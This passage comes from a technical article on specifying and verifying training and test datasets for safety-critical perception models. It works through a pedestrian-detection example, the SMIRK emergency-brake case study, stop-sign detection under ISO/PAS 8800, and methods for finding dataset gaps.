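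| Separation | No person, stretch of road or recording day appears in both the training and the test data |

A dataset that meets one minimum may not meet the other. If 4% of the people counted on the street wear reflective clothing, the 473 scenes will contain about 19 such people, and the team has to record another 74. It should leave these extra scenes out of the calculation for the 1% limit, because they would overrepresent people in reflective clothing.

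The second annotator has to check every scene because very few errors can change the result. If the first annotator overlooks two dim figures that the detector also misses, the test records one failure instead of three and the detector passes. Checking only a small sample would probably not find the two missing boxes.

None of this determines how many training scenes the detector needs. The team could train it on 250, 500 and 1,000 scenes, compare the miss rates on separate validation data, and stop adding scenes when doubling the number barely lowers the miss rate. The number needed may change with the next model.

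### Planning the recordings and the checks

If such encounters occur once per 100,000 km, as assumed earlier, a car driving at random would have to drive about 47 million km to collect the 473 scenes. The team therefore has to stage most of them. If a crew can film six volunteers in one evening's twilight, four crews need about 20 evenings, 473 volunteers and 79 stretches of road. Volunteers may cross more carefully than people on their way home, so the team should also film some ordinary street scenes for comparison.

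Picard and colleagues propose three documents to organise this work. The first, the dataset definition standard, contains general rules for any learned system. Their version has about 50 rules, including one that the recording equipment should be as similar as possible to the equipment used in operation. The second, the dataset requirement specification, applies these rules to one system and adds requirements that come from the system's function. The table above would belong in this document. The third, the dataset verification plan, gives a procedure for checking each requirement, either as a program or as instructions for an inspector.

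The team assigns the work to three experts, one each in the application, the recording equipment and machine learning. For example, the equipment expert might know that a compression setting removes faint detail, while the machine learning expert watches for nearly identical video frames that appear in both the training and test data.

In Picard and colleagues' railway case, the system has to recognise signals by day and night. The team can translate this into a range of light levels or sun elevations. A program then calculates the sun's elevation for every image from its time and GPS position, and compares the distribution with the specified one. This works only if the recording car stored the time and position, which is why Picard and colleagues want the verification plan written before anyone records data.

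In the example, the error in each category of sun elevation must not exceed 10%, but this limit is ambiguous. If it means ten percentage points, a dataset that should contain 5% dusk images could contain none and still pass. With a 10% tolerance relative to the required share, that dataset would fail.

The railway case shows that a team can turn a vague phrase such as "day and night" into a requirement that a program can check. Picard and colleagues report no results from a trained model, so we can't tell from this case whether the resulting data make a model better at reading signals.

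### Two rows of a PFMEA

The team can use the verification plan to check the finished data and a PFMEA, the process analysis that ISO recommended in 2019, to look for errors in how it produces the data. The table compares two rows of a PFMEA, one for a bias and one for a distortion. The ratings are invented and run from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means the current check is unlikely to find the problem. The number in brackets is the product of the three ratings.

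| Field | Bias | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Process step | Recording on the road | Compressing images for storage |
| What goes wrong | The data contain no dusk | Small, dark figures blur into the background |
| Cause | All drivers work a day shift that ends at 5 pm, from April to September | An engineer chose the setting by looking at people close to the car |
| Effect on the detector | It misses more people at dusk | Annotators overlook distant people, and the detector learns to treat them as background |
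| Effect on the car | It brakes late or not at all | It brakes late or not at all |
| Current check | Weekly total of kilometres and images | Average miss rate before and after compression |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 8, 7 (560) | 10, 5, 8 (400) |
| Action | Add early and late shifts; count scenes by sun elevation every week | Keep the original files; compare miss rates for people less than 50 pixels tall |
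| Ratings after the action | 10, 2, 2 (40) | 10, 2, 3 (60) |

Severity stays at 10 because the actions make the error rarer and easier to find, but a collision would be just as bad.

The current check for compression can easily miss the problem because it uses an average. If small, dark figures make up 1% of all labelled people, doubling their miss rate from 30% to 60% raises the overall rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

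Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar comparison of model performance before and after compression, and they add targeted tests for rare, safety-critical scenes. They also advise teams to compress the training, validation and test data in the same way to keep them consistent. However, the detector in the car may receive its images straight from the camera, without this compression. In that case, compressed test images would differ from those the detector receives, so the team should leave the test images as the camera delivers them.

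### SMIRK: a complete derivation in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete derivation of dataset requirements for an emergency brake like the one in the running example. The brake, SMIRK, is an open-source demonstrator that runs only in a driving simulator. The group, from a Swedish research institute and several companies, combined the SOTIF process with guidance from the University of York to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

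When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second model, called a safety cage, checks the image and rejects it if it looks too different from the training data. If the safety cage accepts the image, the car brakes. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

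The hazard analysis identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. The group used these to derive requirements for the detector, which may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m. The group then wrote 20 data requirements, on topics such as clothing, walking speed, viewing angle and the accuracy of bounding boxes, and linked them to the detector requirements in a matrix.

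One requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian at most once per sequence in 99% of all five-image sequences. Because it limits misses over time, it is more relevant to braking than any per-image miss rate, but the matrix links no data requirement to it. It also counts sequences instead of encounters, so the 1% of sequences exempt from the limit could all come from a few people whom the detector misses for seconds.

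The group generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians. Because the simulator offered only eight human figures, they used three for development and three others, including a child and a road worker, for the final verification. They also kept all images from the same sequence together when they divided the development data.

On about 209,000 verification images, the system met every requirement, but only with the safety cage.

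| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The cage solved one problem, but over all distances it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the road worker, the only man in the verification data. The development data contained only people in casual and business clothes, so the cage apparently treated work clothes as unfamiliar, even though it was meant to protect against such gaps in the training data.

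The results for partly visible people show why a requirement needs a number. The data had to include "examples with different levels of occlusion", but the requirement set no minimum. The group counted people as occluded if they touched the edge of the image, as when someone walks into the camera's view. Such people appeared in 1,031 verification images, about 0.5%, and with the cage the system missed 22% of them. The 7% limit applied to the overall results, so it did not reveal this problem.

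In the simulated drives, SMIRK avoided 23 of 25 collisions. In the other two, it braked at the first opportunity but the pedestrian was already too close, so better training data would not have helped.

### Stop signs and the British use case

Hawkins works through a derivation for ISO/PAS 8800 with stop signs instead of pedestrians. The derivation starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Each sign appears in many camera images, so the vehicle can tolerate misses in some of them. The resulting safety requirement is to detect stop signs within 80 m correctly in 95% of images. Two more requirements limit false detections and errors in position.

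Hawkins then replaces all three with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The single score makes models easier to compare, but a detector could reach 0.90 with few false detections and many misses, or the reverse. Hawkins therefore requires the team to show that meeting this threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

The score has to hold across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. One data requirement is to include samples of every viable combination, and another is to include equal numbers of every type of sign. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images and 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 images per type if the types are equally common. Unless many combinations are impossible in practice, the team cannot cover them all for each type of sign.

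The car was meant for British roads but the dataset came from Germany, so the team removed signs that Britain does not use. Warning signs for particular animals were too rare, so the team merged them into one class to balance the dataset. Merging them is harmless if the car should react to all of these animals in the same way, but it changes what the detector learns. The dataset also had too few images of heavy rain, so the team used generative AI to add more.

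People who had not worked on the model created the verification data, which included difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is a setting of the image filter, so the team would still have to work out how many metres of visibility it represents.

### When the test finds a gap

Suppose the pedestrian detector fails in 12 of the 473 scenes, and 8 of the 12 people are wearing reflective clothing. The detector has not met its requirement, and the team has to find out whether more data would help.

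In 2025, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, proposed a method for this step. The group, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, considers the detector's performance acceptable under a set of conditions *o* if

P(*s* ≥ *τ* | *o*) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *s* is its score under those conditions, *τ* the target and 1 − *α* the required confidence. A model can fall short of this for two reasons. Either its score is too low, or the team has too few data to tell. If the detector had succeeded in all of 20 scenes with reflective clothing, for instance, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and the team would need more test scenes before changing anything.

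If the weakness is real, the training data may have a gap at one of three levels, and each gap requires different recordings. The data may contain too few scenes of dusk with reflective clothing, such scenes but with too few people and too many empty streets, or many people who all wear the same jacket.

Moustafa and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty caused by noise or ambiguity in the images. If a person at 60 m is so dark that the pixels contain no trace of an outline, 1,000 similar images will not help. The team then has to return to the SOTIF countermeasures and consider a better camera or an independent radar.

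They propose filling the remaining gaps with synthetic images, retraining the model and repeating the tests. This is a concept, and they report no experiment that shows how well it works.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar loop that continues after release. Cars in operation flag possible errors, annotators correct the labels, and the team retrains the model. They treat further collection as a planning problem of finding the routes that fill the most gaps in the fewest kilometres. In their example, engineers know from experience that cameras may mistake shadows for obstacles, so they simulate scenes with harsh shadows and add them to the test data.

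Each pass through such a loop makes the 473 test scenes less independent, so a team that expects to retrain should record a second test set at the start and leave it unopened.

### Conditions and combinations that no list covers

A dataset can meet its coverage target and still lack an important condition, as Sahu and Carlan found with their component that recognises railway tracks. In their method, the team first names the kind of defect that each measure of data quality can reveal, then adds test images until the measure reaches its target.

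The railway test images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the images, the component's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The coverage measure could not show that fog was missing because nobody had included it as a label. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to count a combination as covered.

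Reviews by several people can extend the list. In the SMIRK project, a formal inspection added two requirements to the first draft, on the size and appearance of pedestrians. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* cites a catalogue of 1,470 hazards for computer vision and argues that test data should cover them. But these hazards form more than a million pairs, and even a list that long may not contain the next unusual situation.

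Borg and colleagues limited the number of combinations with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values at least once. This reduced 2,430 possible scenarios to 25. Pairwise testing can miss problems that need three conditions at once. For the pedestrian detector, reflective clothing, rain and unlit streets might be such a combination. If they occur in 4%, 10% and 20% of the scenes and are independent of one another, the 473 scenes will contain all three together less than once on average. Moustafa and colleagues suggest testing larger combinations only where safety is most at stake, which requires deciding in advance where that is.

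### Artificial snow and real snow

A team can use synthetic images to fill rare combinations, but errors on those images may not carry over to real roads. Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of stop signs, and the share of missed signs rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. This suggests that snow is a weakness, but some of the increase may come from the way the program draws snow. In another test they altered images to activate parts of the neural network that the original data had not reached, and the network missed 98% of the signs. That result may reflect the alterations more than how the network would perform on a road.

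Simulated scenes can also be too empty. In SMIRK's simulator, nothing appears beside the road unless a programmer adds it, so the images contain few objects that the detector could mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders to the training images before the detector could reliably tell pedestrians from simple shapes. Real streets have bins, posts and shop-window dummies, and the group considers it an open question how to specify such counterexamples for synthetic data.

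A team can check its synthetic images by comparing the detector's failure rates on real and simulated scenes of the same condition. If the detector fails in 2% of real dusk scenes and 10% of simulated ones, the simulated scenes are a poor basis for estimating risk, though they may still help to find weaknesses. The team cannot run this check for the conditions it most wants to simulate, because it has never recorded them.

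### Thresholds that someone has to choose

SMIRK also has to detect pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the York guidance and then confirmed in tests that it worked for their system. They calculate accuracy by dividing correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96%. A team that calculates accuracy differently could use the same threshold but require a different level of performance.

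Sahu and Carlan write that trusting a measure and a threshold found by experiment "is currently the only choice". It is also unclear whether one performance target suits every triggering condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* examines this question for lidar.

The calculation behind the 1% limit in the worked example assumes that people pushing bicycles at dusk are the only source of dangerous failures. If the manufacturer allowed this situation a tenth of its total risk, the limit would fall to 0.1%. The test would then need about 4,700 scenes instead of 473, and the four crews would be out for about 200 evenings instead of 20.
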